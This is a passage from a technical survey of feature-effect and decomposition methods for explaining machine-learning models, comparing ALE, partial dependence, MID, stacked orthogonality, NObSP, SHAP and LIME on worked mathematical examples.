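and zero for everything else. No pair contains a disguised −x3. But the two pair terms are not zero, as they were in the repaired PD decomposition, because knowing x1 or x2 helps to predict the other.

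### Why ALE meets all six requirements

Iwasawa and Matsumori prove that ALE is an interaction decomposition by checking the conditions of their construction theorem on L_J.

For P2*, suppose g has no joint part in J. Its mixed derivative over J is zero, so L_J accumulates zeros and returns zero.

For P3*, suppose g depends only on the features in J. Averaging over the other features then has no effect, and accumulating the mixed derivative returns g plus terms that have no joint part in J, because each has at least one feature fixed at its lower bound.

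P6* applies when all the features are independent. The conditional average in L_J is then an ordinary marginal average, and swapping that average with the derivative shows that L_J(g) and PD_J have the same mixed derivative. They can therefore differ only by terms that each omit at least one feature in J. P1 to P6 then follow from the recursion in the theorem.

The proof assumes that f has all the mixed derivatives involved, that each feature has a smallest value, and that one may exchange the average over the other features with differentiation and integration over J. Iwasawa and Matsumori refer to the 2020 version of the ALE paper for the detailed smoothness conditions. (Normal features have no smallest value, but in the running example the starting corner cancelled anyway.)

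Smoothness matters in practice because many models are tree ensembles, whose predictions change only in jumps. Their derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the derivative formula would give flat curves. Apley instead defines the effects through differences over small intervals and lets the intervals shrink.

A test function from Gkolemis and colleagues shows how feature-effect methods can miss an interaction. It contains the term −5·x2 when x3 is negative and +5·x2 when x3 is positive, with all features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The ALE curve for x2 is flat because the two slopes cancel, so Gkolemis and colleagues add the standard deviation of the local effects, which is 5 and reveals the cancellation. For x3, their derivative-based standard deviation is zero, which they take as confirmation that x3 is unrelated to the output. But if x2 = 1, moving x3 from −0.1 to 0.1 raises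 the prediction by 10. The derivative misses this jump, which would show up in differences across a bin containing x3 = 0.

The same issue affects the top-order component, which uses all the features. Apley defines it as what remains of f after subtracting all the other components, so the components sum to f by definition. Iwasawa and Matsumori prefer to apply the same recursion to the full set as to every other set, so that the exact sum is a result of the method. For smooth functions the two definitions agree. Applying literal derivatives to a tree would make every component between the constant and the top zero. Apley's top term would then hold the entire centred model, as in the trivial decomposition, while the recursive one would be zero and the components would clearly not sum to f.

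### A second method that qualifies

Self-consistency is a reason to prefer ALE to the PD shortcut or to conditional expectations, but not to the repaired PD decomposition, which meets the same six requirements. The same holds for Iwasawa and Matsumori's own comparison with a representative value, which they call the CE-based decomposition.

The reference value r of a feature can be its mean, median or mode. For one feature, the method takes the conditional average of the difference between the function at the feature's actual value and at r. For larger sets, it uses an alternating difference between the actual and reference values, followed by the usual recursion. If g has no joint part in J, the alternating difference is zero. If g depends only on J, the difference is g plus terms that fix some feature at its reference value. When the features are independent, the conditional average equals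 the marginal average. The three conditions therefore hold, and since the argument uses no derivatives, it applies directly to tree ensembles.

The next table compares the three qualifying methods on the running example at ρ = 0.5, with the CE-based reference values at 0.

| | Repaired PD | ALE | CE-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | 0 | 0.25·(x1² − 1) | 0.5·(x1² − 1) |
| Variance of that main effect | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
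| Interaction | x1·x2 − 0.5 | x1·x2 − 0.25·(x1² + x2²) | x1·x2 − 0.5·(x1² + x2²) + 0.5 |
| Variance of the interaction | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |

The CE-based main effect is twice the ALE one because it compares x1 = 0 with x1 = 2 in a single step, while ALE adds up many small steps. The slope in x1 is x2, which averages 1 among inputs with x1 = 2. The CE-based method applies this average slope to the whole interval from 0 to 2 and gets a rise of 2. ALE uses the average slope at each point in the interval, which increases from 0 to 1, and gets a rise of 1.

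The long comparison has two drawbacks. First, the result depends on the reference value. With r = 1 instead of 0, the CE-based main effect becomes 0.5·(x1² − x1 − 1), whose minimum is at x1 = 0.5. Second, the method evaluates f far from the data. At ρ = 0.95, inputs with x1 = 2 have x2 near 1.9, so the method evaluates f at (0, 1.9), where x2 is about six standard deviations from the values typical for x1 = 0. The CE-based method therefore meets every formal requirement that ALE meets, but it lacks ALE's main practical advantage of staying close to the data.

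### Main effects that come from the correlation

The model in the running example is a pure product, and its ALE main effects exist only because the features are correlated. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers this a serious defect. She works out what PD and ALE estimate for the linear model with an interaction,

f = β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2 + β3·x1·x2,

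where the features are normal with means μ1 and μ2. Let b be the slope in the regression of x1 on x2. Then, up to constants,

PD: (β2 + β3·μ1)·x2

ALE: (β2 + β3·(μ1 − b·μ2))·x2 + (β3·b/2)·x2².

If β3 = 0, PD and ALE both reduce to β2·x2. Otherwise PD is a straight line that doesn't depend on the correlation between x1 and x2, while ALE has a quadratic term that does. In her numerical example, x1 has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, x2 has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, β2 is −0.5 and β3 is 0.1. PD has slope 0.5 at any correlation. At a correlation of −0.9, ALE is 2.3·x2 − 0.018·x2², and its slope falls from 0.86 at x2 = 40 to 0.14 at x2 = 60. At +0.9, ALE is −1.3·x2 + 0.018·x2², and its slope rises from 0.14 to 0.86 over the same range.

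The curved term in an M-plot is exactly twice as large as the one in ALE. Grömping concludes that ALE has the same problem with local changes that M-plots have with the function itself. She adds that because the main effects take over part of the interaction, ALE interaction plots must lack that part.

Apley had already discussed x1·x2 and cautiously defended its U-shaped ALE curve. If ρ is large and positive, raising x1 usually raises the prediction when x1 is positive and lowers it when x1 is negative. The U-shaped curve shows this pattern, while the flat PD line hides it. Even so, Apley considers it unclear whether main effects mean anything when dependent features interact strongly, and he calls the debate largely academic because nobody should read the main effects alone in such a case. Grömping replies that the same argument would also justify M-plots.

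Her comparison with M-plots goes too far in one respect, because M-plots distort even x1 + x2, whereas ALE distorts nothing when features do not interact. But she is right that the ALE curve depends on the data as well as the model. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the curve's slope at x1 = 2 is 1, which is the correct average slope among inputs with x1 = 2. The rise of 1 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2 is harder to interpret. Changing x1 from 0 to 2 would change predictions by 0 on average with the x2 values found at x1 = 0, and by 2 with those found at x1 = 2. The rise of 1 describes neither group because it accumulates slopes from different inputs. PD directly gives the average effect of setting x1 while leaving everything else alone.

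Grömping's simulations show a drawback of that answer. She drew 2,000 data points from the model above and fitted random forests. At a correlation of −0.9, a forest that considered one randomly chosen feature at each split explained 95.3% of the variance in its training data. But over a grid covering the whole range of both features, its mean squared error was 336, compared with 0.04 for the correctly specified linear model. The forest's PD curve for x2 was almost flat. Its ALE curve rose through the middle of the range at roughly the slope of the true effect and dipped slightly at the ends.

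She still prefers PD, plotted with the individual curves it averages. For strongly correlated features, she suggests computing PD separately within bands of the correlated feature and drawing each curve only where that band has data. She also notes that ALE can approximate PD with little computation if the plotted feature's column is shuffled first. Shuffling removes the correlation, and the two methods then agree, as P6 requires.

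### Importance scores from ALE

A feature's effect curve can also be summarized as a single importance score. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, define the main-effect importance of a feature as the variance of its ALE main effect. In the running example, this is ρ²/2, or 0.125 at ρ = 0.5. If the features were independent, it would be zero even though every prediction depends on x1, so Zhu and Apley also define a total importance that includes interactions.

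One version adds the feature's main effect to all its pair interactions and takes the variance of the sum. For x1 in the running example, this gives 1 − ρ²/2 = 0.875. This version misses interactions of three or more features, so Zhu and Apley suggest first checking how much of the model's variance the constant, main effects and pair interactions explain together.

Their other versions cover interactions of every order without computing them. Ordinary ALE averages the local effects in each bin, then adds up the averages. The new versions keep the local effects separate, link one from each bin into a path, and accumulate along each path, producing a collection of curves instead of one. The total importance is the variance over both the feature's values and the choice of curve.

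In the running example, the local effect x2 at x1 = z is normal with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². Linking equal quantiles and starting each curve at x1 = 0 gives

(ρ/2)·x1² + √(1 − ρ²)·q·x1,

where q is the standard normal value for that quantile. The variance is ρ²/2 + (1 − ρ²), which is 0.875 again.

Zhu and Apley prove that the total importance is never smaller than the main-effect importance, and that the two are equal if and only if f is additive in the feature, meaning that f is g(x_j) plus a function of the other features. Both then equal the variance of g(X_j). Because the curves average to the ordinary ALE curve, up to a constant, the total variance is the variance of the ALE curve plus the average spread of the curves around it. The spread is zero only when all the local effects at a given value of the feature are the same. In the running example, the spread contributes 1 − ρ² =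 0.75.

Noise in the fitted model can inflate the differences between paths in the quantile version, because this version puts the smallest local effects from every bin on one path and the largest on another. A second version reduces this problem by linking data points with similar values of the other features, particularly the features that interact with the one in question.

For a linear model in which x1 has coefficient β1, the ALE importance of x1 is β1², regardless of how correlated the features are. Zhu and Apley compare this with conditional permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows after shuffling x1 only among inputs with similar values of the other features. When x1 has correlation ρ with one other feature, that score is 2·β1²·(1 − ρ²), which shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1.

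The ALE scores don't add up to the variance of f, and Zhu and Apley argue that they shouldn't. If f = x1 + x2 and x1 and x2 have a correlation close to −1, f hardly varies. Scores that divided up its variance would then be near zero for both features, even though raising either one by a unit raises the prediction by a unit.

They also trained neural networks on 100 simulated datasets along the line x2 = x1, with the target x1 + x2² plus noise. The true standard deviations of the two terms are about 0.293 and 0.304. The square roots of the main-effect importances averaged 0.288 and 0.307, with standard deviations of 0.036 and 0.031 across the 100 networks. Ordinary permutation importance, which shuffles a column over its whole range and so relies on predictions far from the data, varied two to four times as much relative to its mean. In the most extreme case, its scores for the two features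 were 0.201 and 0.930.

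## Fitting the components to the model directly

PD and ALE define each component separately, so the few components people plot may not add up to something close to f. For a model with ten features, most readers see ten curves and perhaps a few surfaces. If the components they don't see account for much of f, the plots are a poor guide to the model's predictions.

In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the main effects of f = x1·x2 leave all of its variance unexplained with PD, 45% with ALE and 40% with the CE-based method. No pair of curves, one in each feature, can leave less than 36% unexplained. The main effects of generalised functional ANOVA, 0.4·(x1² − 1) and 0.4·(x2² − 1), reach this minimum. This suggests first finding the low-order sum closest to f and then dividing that sum into components.

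### Maximum interpretation decomposition

Iwasawa and Matsumori developed a method of this kind, maximum interpretation decomposition (MID), and the package midr by Asashiba and colleagues implements it. The user picks an order m, in practice 1 or 2. Let F_m be the sum of the constant and all components with at most m features. MID chooses the F_m that minimises

U = E[(f(X) − F_m(X))²] / Var(f(X)),

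which Asashiba and colleagues call the uninterpreted variation ratio. The top component, which uses all d features, takes whatever remains of f, and any components between order m and the top are zero.

Minimising U determines the sum F_m but not how to divide it between main effects and pairs. To settle the division, MID requires every component to average zero given any smaller set of its own features, the same condition as in generalised functional ANOVA. This condition doesn't make the fit worse, because any average taken out of a pair can be added to a main effect. If several decompositions meet both requirements, MID uses the one whose components have the smallest total mean square.

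To compute the components, midr places a grid of points along each numerical feature and gives each point a coefficient. Between grid points the curve is a straight line. With points at 80, 100 and 120 square metres, the effect at 90 is half the coefficient at 80 plus half the coefficient at 100. In symbols,

f_j(x_j) = Σ β_s·χ_s(x_j), summed over the grid points s,

where the weights χ_s(x_j) add up to 1 at every value of the feature. For a pair, midr multiplies the two features' weights, so five points per feature give 25 coefficients.

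The grid also makes the centring condition workable, because the package imposes the condition along each grid line. With continuous features, almost no two rows share the same value of x1, so the average over rows with a given x1 usually covers one row. Requiring that average to be zero would force every interaction to zero at every data point.

The constant is the average prediction, and solving one least-squares problem gives all the other coefficients. With 16 features, 25 points for each main effect and 5 × 5 for each pair, there are 3,400 coefficients. Solving for them on 10,000 rows took about 18 seconds with the fastest algorithm and 55 seconds with the one that also finds the smallest solution when several fit equally well. The current manual, R-universe's *Learning from Black-Box Models by Maximum Interpretation Decomposition* (2026), adds an optional penalty on abrupt changes of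 slope between neighbouring grid points. The penalty smooths the curves but makes the fit somewhat worse.

Asashiba and colleagues tried the method on a neural network trained on 2,000 simulated rows with ten independent features. The target was

10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 + noise.

A surrogate with ten main effects and 45 pairwise interactions left 0.12% of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained on the training data and 0.53% on new data. The gap shows that a surrogate can overfit the predictions it is fitted to. The test was easy because the target has no interaction of more than two features. In an example on RDocumentation, a site that hosts manuals for R packages, 12 main effects and 66 pairwise interactions left 1.6% unexplained for a random forest that predicts Boston house prices. On held-out data, the surrogate's predictions typically differed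 from the forest's by $1,100, while the forest's typically differed from the actual prices by $3,400.

Since the fit uses predictions only at the data points, MID never evaluates f at unrealistic inputs. Asashiba and colleagues call a method pragmatically stable if it gives the same components to any two functions that agree on all inputs that can occur. When they repeated Apley's simulation with 50 neural networks, the MID curves were close to both the ALE curves and the true curves every time.

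### A curve for a feature the model ignores

The best low-order fit can include a feature that f does not use, as the earlier example with features of ±1 suggested. For a continuous version, suppose X1 and X2 are independent and standard normal, and f = x1·x2. A third feature, which f does not use, is X3 = X1·X2 + noise, where the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5.

To find the best sum of one-feature functions, reverse the signs of x1 and x3 together. The distribution of the data stays the same and f changes sign, so the best fit must change sign too. A curve in x2 can't do that unless it is zero. Reversing x2 and x3 rules out a curve in x1 in the same way, which leaves only a curve in x3. The best straight line has slope

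Cov(f, X3) / Var(X3) = 1/1.25 = 0.8,

and it explains 80% of the variance of f. The best curve explains at least as much.

A minimal decomposition has no component for x3. But curves in x1 and x2 alone explain none of the variance here, since f averages zero at every x1 and at every x2. The best additive fit includes x3 and explains at least 80% of the variance, so no method can always return both the best additive fit and a minimal decomposition.

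The curve 0.8·x3 is a very good compact description of the predictions on realistic inputs, but it is wrong as a guide to which features the model uses. A small U does not rule out this error. If the standard deviation of the noise is 0.1, the curve leaves at most 1% of the variance unexplained.

With m = 2, MID can use the pair {1, 2}, which reproduces f exactly, and x3 gets no effect. Whether x3 appears in the plots therefore depends on whether the analyst included pairs. Using order 2 doesn't always remove the conflict, though. Suppose f = x1·x2·x3, where the three features are independent, and a fourth feature x4 is that product plus noise. The order-2 fit again gives an effect to a feature that f ignores, in this case x4.

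Exact copies of a feature lead to the same conflict even for an additive model. Suppose f = x1 and X2 always equals X1. Then f agrees with x2 on every possible input, so a pragmatically stable method must treat the two functions the same way. MID's tie-breaking rule gives 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, whereas PD assigns the whole effect to x1.

Of the six requirements, MID at order 1 fails P2 and P3 in the x3 example. It fails P3 because rebuilding a function of x1 and x2 requires the main effect of x3 and the three-feature component. MID passes P4 and P5 when the solution is unique. A second pass fits each low-order component perfectly and extracts nothing of low order from the remainder, because the remainder is uncorrelated with every low-order function. MID also recovers additive models, because it fits them perfectly.

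Generalised functional ANOVA assigns no effect to x3, as it did with features of ±1, because the product x1·x2 already meets the method's constraint, hierarchical orthogonality, as a pair component. The resulting main effects are not the best additive fit, because the best fit leaves a remainder that averages zero at every value of every feature. Hierarchical orthogonality makes f12 average zero at each value of x1 and at each value of x2, but it does not constrain the average of f12 at a given value of x3.

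*A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) states that, in general, two different components are sure to be orthogonal only if one's feature set contains the other's. With three features, the seven components other than the constant form 21 pairs, and in 12 of them one set contains the other. The other nine pairs consist of two main effects (three pairs), two two-feature interactions (three), or a main effect and the interaction of the other two features (three). Only pairs of the last kind can spoil the additive fit.

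### Stacked orthogonality

*Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, by David Köhler, David Rügamer and colleagues, keeps all the interactions but still gives the main effects as much of f as possible. It groups the components into levels by their number of features. Stacked orthogonality requires the sum of all components at level k to be uncorrelated with the sum of all components at lower levels:

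E[(Σ f_S over |S| = k) · (Σ f_T over |T| < k)] = 0, for every k,

with every component except the constant averaging zero. Unlike hierarchical orthogonality, this compares all the pair interactions together with the main effects of all the features, including x3.

The equation alone is a weak condition because it sets only one number to zero per level. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, main effects of 0.4·(x1² − 1) and 0.4·(x2² − 1) satisfy it. So do two flat main effects, and so does a main effect of 0.5·(x1² − 1) for x1 with none for x2. The algorithm that Köhler and colleagues use is stricter and determines which main effects result.

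They first evaluate f at a sample of inputs and train a neural additive model on the results. This is a sum of small neural networks, one for each feature, one for each pair, and so on. Since nothing stops the pair networks from absorbing main effects, a second stage separates the levels after training, starting from the top. With three features, the algorithm

1. projects the three-feature component onto the space of lower-order functions, moves that projection into the lower-order components and keeps the remainder
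2. does the same with the sum of the pair components, moving what one-feature functions can express into the main effects.

The order matters because the first step may add one-feature functions to the pairs, which the second step then removes. Neither step requires retraining. The "space of lower-order functions" consists of the functions that can be made by combining the outputs of the small networks' last hidden layers, so the main effects are the best additive fit only within that space.

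In the x3 example, an ideal run of this algorithm would give x3 a curve g3(x3) of about 0.8·x3, and the interactions would have to add up to x1·x2 − g3(x3). The component for {1, 2} can't contain a function of x3, so −g3(x3) ends up in interactions that include feature 3. Plots of those interactions would show x3 interacting with other features, even though the model doesn't use x3.

The method's advantage is a clean split of the variance by level. The shares I_1, I_2 and so on are never negative and add up to 1, unlike the generalised indices for single components. Köhler and colleagues define the degree of interpretability as I_1 + I_2, the share of variance that curves and surfaces can show. The running example has I_1 = 0.64 and I_2 = 0.36.

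The application is a random forest that predicts the biological condition of streams in the Chesapeake Bay watershed in the United States. The outcome is an index from 0 to 100, based on samples of small invertebrates from stream beds, and the features describe climate, land use and the watershed. The predictions are meant to inform policy as well as to cover unsurveyed streams, so environmental managers need to know the direction and strength of each effect. The main effects explained 90.8% of the variance of the forest's predictions. The curves therefore capture most of the variation in the predictions, but some may still reflect interactions between other features, as the curve for x3 did.

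In a May 2026 talk on the method, Matthias Schmid, one of its developers, said that overfitting is not a concern at the training stage, since the additive model should match the predictions as closely as possible and the predictions contain no noise. The midr experiment suggests some caution, because its surrogate was also fitted to noiseless predictions, yet its unexplained share was more than four times as large on new data as on the training data. Schmid also noted that the effects are useful only if the original model predicts well, and that with many features one has to choose the effects of interest and put everything else into the last term.

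### Oblique projections inside a neural network

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) uses the network's internal structure, whereas the methods so far need only the model's predictions. In most neural networks the last layer is linear, so the prediction is w·z + b, where z is the list of outputs from the previous layer and w and b are fixed weights. All the nonlinearity is in how z depends on the inputs.

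For each feature k, they run the data through the network twice. The first run keeps only feature k and sets every other feature to zero, which is its mean after standardisation. The second keeps every other feature and sets feature k to zero. Call the centred outputs Z_k and Z_(k). The effect of feature k then comes from three regressions:

1. Regress the predictions on Z_(k) and keep the residuals.
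2. Regress Z_k on Z_(k) and keep the residuals.
3. Regress the first residuals on the second, which gives a list of coefficients β_k.

The main effect is g_k(x_k) = z_k·β_k, where z_k is the row of Z_k for that value of the feature. This is an oblique projection, like those of Il Idrissi and colleagues. It attributes to feature k only what the other features can't explain, so it avoids the double counting that occurs with conditional expectations.

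With two features, the procedure amounts to a least-squares fit of one curve per feature. On the running example, it should give curves close to 0.4·(x² − 1) if the hidden units are flexible enough. With three or more features, the result differs from the best additive fit because Z_(k) can also contain interactions among the other features. If the network ignores feature k, setting it to zero changes no prediction, so Z_(k) reproduces the predictions exactly, step 1 leaves nothing, and the effect is zero. NObSP therefore gives x3 no effect in the x3 example, apart from a small error from the regularisation that stabilises the regressions.

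The method has two drawbacks. Its result depends on the hidden layer as well as on f, so two networks with identical predictions can receive different main effects. It also creates some unrealistic inputs, although Caicedo and colleagues present it as avoiding those that PD creates. When features are strongly correlated, an input with one feature at 2 and the rest at zero may be far from any data.

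A recovery test used 1,000 simulated rows with the target |x1| + x2³ + e^x3 + sin(2·x4) and a fifth feature with no effect. The estimated curves matched the true functions with an R² of 0.989. Two methods that score features for one prediction at a time had lower R² values. KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, reached 0.966, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline input, reached 0.922. The average effect assigned to the unused feature was 0.009, compared with 0.014 for KernelSHAP and 0.022 for Integrated Gradients. The target is additive, so the test shows little about how the method behaves when features interact.

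NObSP's curves summed to the network's output with an R² of 0.975, while the other two methods matched it exactly by construction. Caicedo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to interactions, which NObSP leaves in a single residual. On real data sets, where nobody knows the true components, they compared changes in the network's output with changes in the explanations for pairs of similar inputs. NObSP did best on two data sets, and KernelSHAP did best on most of the others. Separating the residual into pair interactions would take further projections for every pair of features. Caicedo and colleagues also tried using the size of the residual as a diagnostic, but the results were hard to interpret.

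## Why Shapley values and LIME scores are not component functions

KernelSHAP, one of the methods that Caicedo and colleagues compared with NObSP, gives each feature a number for one prediction at a time. The numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. They can equal the values of the main effects at that input if the model is additive, but not if it has interactions.

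### Sharing one prediction among the features

The numbers are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The calculation needs v(S), the amount a subgroup S would earn on its own, for every subgroup. Members join one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in v when they join. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over all orders.

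SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as the members. The worth v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. With two features, the score of feature 1 is

φ1 = ½·[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(1, 2) − v(2)].

For a large house with two bathrooms in the ten-house data, and the price model with the bonus of 40, the worths computed from PD are 291 with nothing known, 345 with size known, 320 with bathrooms known and 390 with both. When size is added first, it contributes 54 and bathrooms then contribute 45. When bathrooms are added first, they contribute 29 and size then contributes 70. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 62 for size and 37 for bathrooms, which add up to 99, the difference between 390 and 291.

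This version, called marginal or interventional SHAP, is the one KernelSHAP approximates. Conditional SHAP, or observational SHAP, instead uses E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] as the worth. For the same house, the one-feature worths become 372 and 362, and the scores become 54.5 and 44.5, which also add up to 99.

### The score of one feature depends on the others

The marginal SHAP score for size is 52 for a large house with one bathroom and 62 for the large house with two. The houses are the same size, so no function of size alone can return both scores. SHAP therefore fails the second minimal condition for a decomposition, that each component depends only on its own features.

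In the running example, f = x1·x2, the marginal worths are ρ with nothing known, 0 with either feature known and x1·x2 with both. Each feature gets half of the total:

φ1 = φ2 = (x1·x2 − ρ)/2.

At ρ = 0.5 and x1 = 2, feature 1's score is 1.75 if x2 = 2 and −2.25 if x2 = −2. The conditional version adds (ρ/2)·(x1² − x2²) to feature 1's score and subtracts it from feature 2's, so its scores also depend on both features.

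When a model f has interactions, any method whose one-feature scores add up to the prediction must give at least one feature a score that depends on other features. If every score depended only on its own feature, f would be a sum of one-feature functions and so would have no interactions.

People often plot the scores from many inputs against the feature's value. In the running example, this gives a cloud of points instead of a curve. The average score at a given x1 is (ρ/2)·(x1² − 1), which happens to match the ALE main effect. But at x1 = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the scores scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.87, and all of this scatter comes from x2.

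### What a score is made of

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, write the score of feature i in terms of components:

φ_i = f_i + ½·Σ f_ij + ⅓·Σ f_ijk + … + (1/d)·f_(1…d),

where each sum covers all the sets of that size that contain i. Each component is shared equally among its features. Game theorists already knew the formula. Hiabu and colleagues show that for marginal SHAP it determines the scores without the Shapley axioms or a sum over joining orders.

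Shapley values divide each component equally among its features because the features join the group in a random order. The group's worth is the sum of the components whose features have all joined. A three-feature component is therefore added when the last of its three features joins, and each of the three is equally likely to be last.

This formula must use the components that match the chosen worth function. For marginal SHAP, these come from the naive PD split without centring. In the running example, that split has main effects of −ρ and an interaction of x1·x2 + ρ, so the score is −ρ + (x1·x2 + ρ)/2, as before. The repaired PD split can give different scores. For x1·x2·x3 in Iwasawa and Matsumori's counterexample, marginal SHAP gives feature 3 the score (x1·x2·x3 + x3)/3, while applying the formula to the repaired components gives (x1·x2·x3 + 2·x3)/3. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that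 every decomposition has its own worth function, and so its own Shapley scores.

Adding the shares together loses information. Suppose two features are independent with mean zero. At the input (1, 1), the models x1 + x2 and 2·x1·x2 both predict 2, and each feature gets a score of 1 in both models. A reader can't tell from these scores that one model is purely additive and the other is a pure interaction.

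A main effect and an interaction can also cancel in a Shapley value. Hiabu and colleagues use the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, feature 1 has a main effect of 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is zero. Feature 2 receives the whole difference of −1.7 between the prediction and the average prediction. Yet raising x1 by one unit at this input lowers the prediction by 0.4.

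The usual SHAP importance of a feature is the average absolute value of its score over the data. It has the same problem, because the shares that make up the score cancel before the absolute value is taken. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each share before adding them up. The input above then contributes 0.8 to feature 1's importance instead of 0.

### The case for SHAP, and for higher orders

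If the model is additive, all the interaction terms in the formula are zero under marginal SHAP, so the score of feature i is its main effect, no matter how strongly the features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this by training an additive model on census data about commuting and running KernelSHAP on it. For the feature they plotted, the scores almost exactly matched the model's curve, including its jumps.

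They extend the result to models with interactions. The Shapley interaction index of two features is a double difference of worths,

v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅),

and with more features it averages such differences over the groups of other features that may already have joined. Bordt and von Luxburg use these indices to define n-Shapley values, which give a score to every set of up to n features. At n = 1 they are the ordinary scores. At n = 2, each pair gets its interaction index, and each single feature gives up half the index of every pair it belongs to.

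In the running example, the pair's index is x1·x2 + ρ. Subtracting half of it from (x1·x2 − ρ)/2 leaves −ρ for each feature. These are the components of the naive split without centring, and feature 1's score no longer depends on x2.

If f has no interactions of more than n features, the n-Shapley values for marginal SHAP are component functions. Two alternative indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, then return the same components. If n is too low, the indices mix components again and can do so in different ways. For x1·x2·x3 with independent features of mean zero, second-order n-Shapley values give each pair one half of the product and each single feature minus one sixth, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair one third and each single feature nothing.

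At n = d, the n-Shapley values are a full decomposition for any model. Bordt and von Luxburg illustrate this with a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income from ten features. At n = 1, the scores for age form a wide cloud. The cloud narrows at n = 2 and n = 4 and becomes a curve at n = 10.

The quality of the resulting decomposition depends on the worth function. Marginal averages give the naive PD split, including the spurious −x3 term for features 1 and 3 in the counterexample. Conditional averages give the conditional-expectation decomposition, which fails additive recovery. For f = x1 + x2 and correlation ρ, conditional SHAP gives feature 1 the score (1 + ρ/2)·x1 − (ρ/2)·x2, which depends on x2 even though the model has no interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore guarantee recovery for conditional SHAP only when the features are independent.

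High-order interactions are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose only component besides the constant is a single interaction of k features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each average. With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order effects that the function doesn't have. For k = 3, these disappeared as the sample grew. For k = 7, the estimates reliably showed that a high-order interaction existed, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples.

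### Axioms about games and properties of models

The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy certain axioms. The scores must add up to the worth of the whole group, be linear in the groups' worths, and not depend on how the members are labelled. A member who adds the same amount to every group they join must receive that amount, so a member who never adds anything receives zero.

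These axioms constrain what happens to v, but a user of SHAP wants to know about f. Gevaert and Saeys show the gap with f = x1, where the two features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation σ. The model does not use feature 2. But under conditional averages, v(2) = E[X1 | X2 = x2] = σ·x2, so knowing feature 2 changes the worth. The axiom about members who never add anything doesn't apply, and the scores are

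φ1 = x1 − (σ/2)·x2 and φ2 = (σ/2)·x2.

At the input (0, 1), feature 2 therefore gets σ/2 and feature 1 gets −σ/2. (Gevaert and Saeys print −σ/2 for feature 2 because their calculation swaps the two conditional averages. Their conclusion, that an unused feature gets a nonzero score, is unaffected.)

They propose functional axioms, which refer to f directly. The functional null axiom requires that if f does not use a feature, every set containing that feature gets a score of zero. The functional dummy axiom covers a feature that enters f only through its own additive term. That feature's score may depend only on the feature's own value, and every larger set containing the feature must get a score of zero.

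Their example for the dummy axiom is f = x1 + x2 with the same features. It also mistakenly uses x1 − σ/2 for the average of X1 + X2 at a given x1, which leads to an interaction of σ. The correct average is (1 + σ)·x1, as in the conditional-expectation decomposition, which makes the interaction −σ·(x1 + x2). Bordt and von Luxburg obtain the same expression. Conditional SHAP still violates the functional dummy axiom, but the false interaction varies with the input. It is −2σ at (1, 1) and zero at (1, −1).

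Gevaert and Saeys prove that scores satisfying the null axiom for v also satisfy the functional null axiom if the underlying decomposition preserves independence, and that the dummy axiom carries over in the same way if the decomposition preserves additivity. The marginal decomposition is minimal and has both properties, so marginal SHAP satisfies both functional axioms. Marginal SHAP can still give interchangeable features different scores. For f = x1 + x2 with feature means 0 and 3, the scores at (1, 1) are 1 and −2.

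Gevaert and Saeys offer these axioms as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as requirements for every explanation. Someone looking for indirect influence may reasonably want to credit an unused feature for its correlation with a feature the model uses, but the resulting score can't be a component of a minimal decomposition.

### LIME by the same test

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, also scores the features of one prediction. According to Gevaert and Saeys, for tabular data LIME creates altered copies of the input by replacing various sets of features with baseline values, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from whether each feature kept its original value, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

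For the running example, suppose the baseline is 0 for both features and the four possible copies have equal weight. At the input (2, 2), the model returns 4 when both features are kept and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit has an intercept of −1 and a coefficient of 2 for each feature. At any input (x1, x2), each feature's score is x1·x2/2, so the score of feature 1 depends on x2, as with SHAP.

LIME can also fail completeness. With both features kept, the fitted model returns −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, but the prediction is 4. Giving more weight to copies that keep more features changes the coefficients, but each score remains a fixed multiple of x1·x2 as long as the weights depend only on which features were kept.

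If f is additive, the linear model fits all the copies exactly. The score of feature 1 is then g1(x1) − g1(b1), where g1 is the feature's term in f and b1 is its baseline value. So LIME, like marginal SHAP, recovers the curves of an additive model up to constants.

### Why explanation methods disagree

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) classifies explanation methods mainly by two choices. The first is how to remove features, which can be done by setting them to a baseline or by taking marginal or conditional averages. The second is how much of a feature's interactions to include in its score. The score can be the main effect alone, the main effect plus an equal share of each interaction, as in SHAP, or the main effect plus every interaction in full.

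The table shows all nine combinations applied to feature 1 in the running example, with x1 = 2, x2 = −1, ρ = 0.5 and a baseline of 0.

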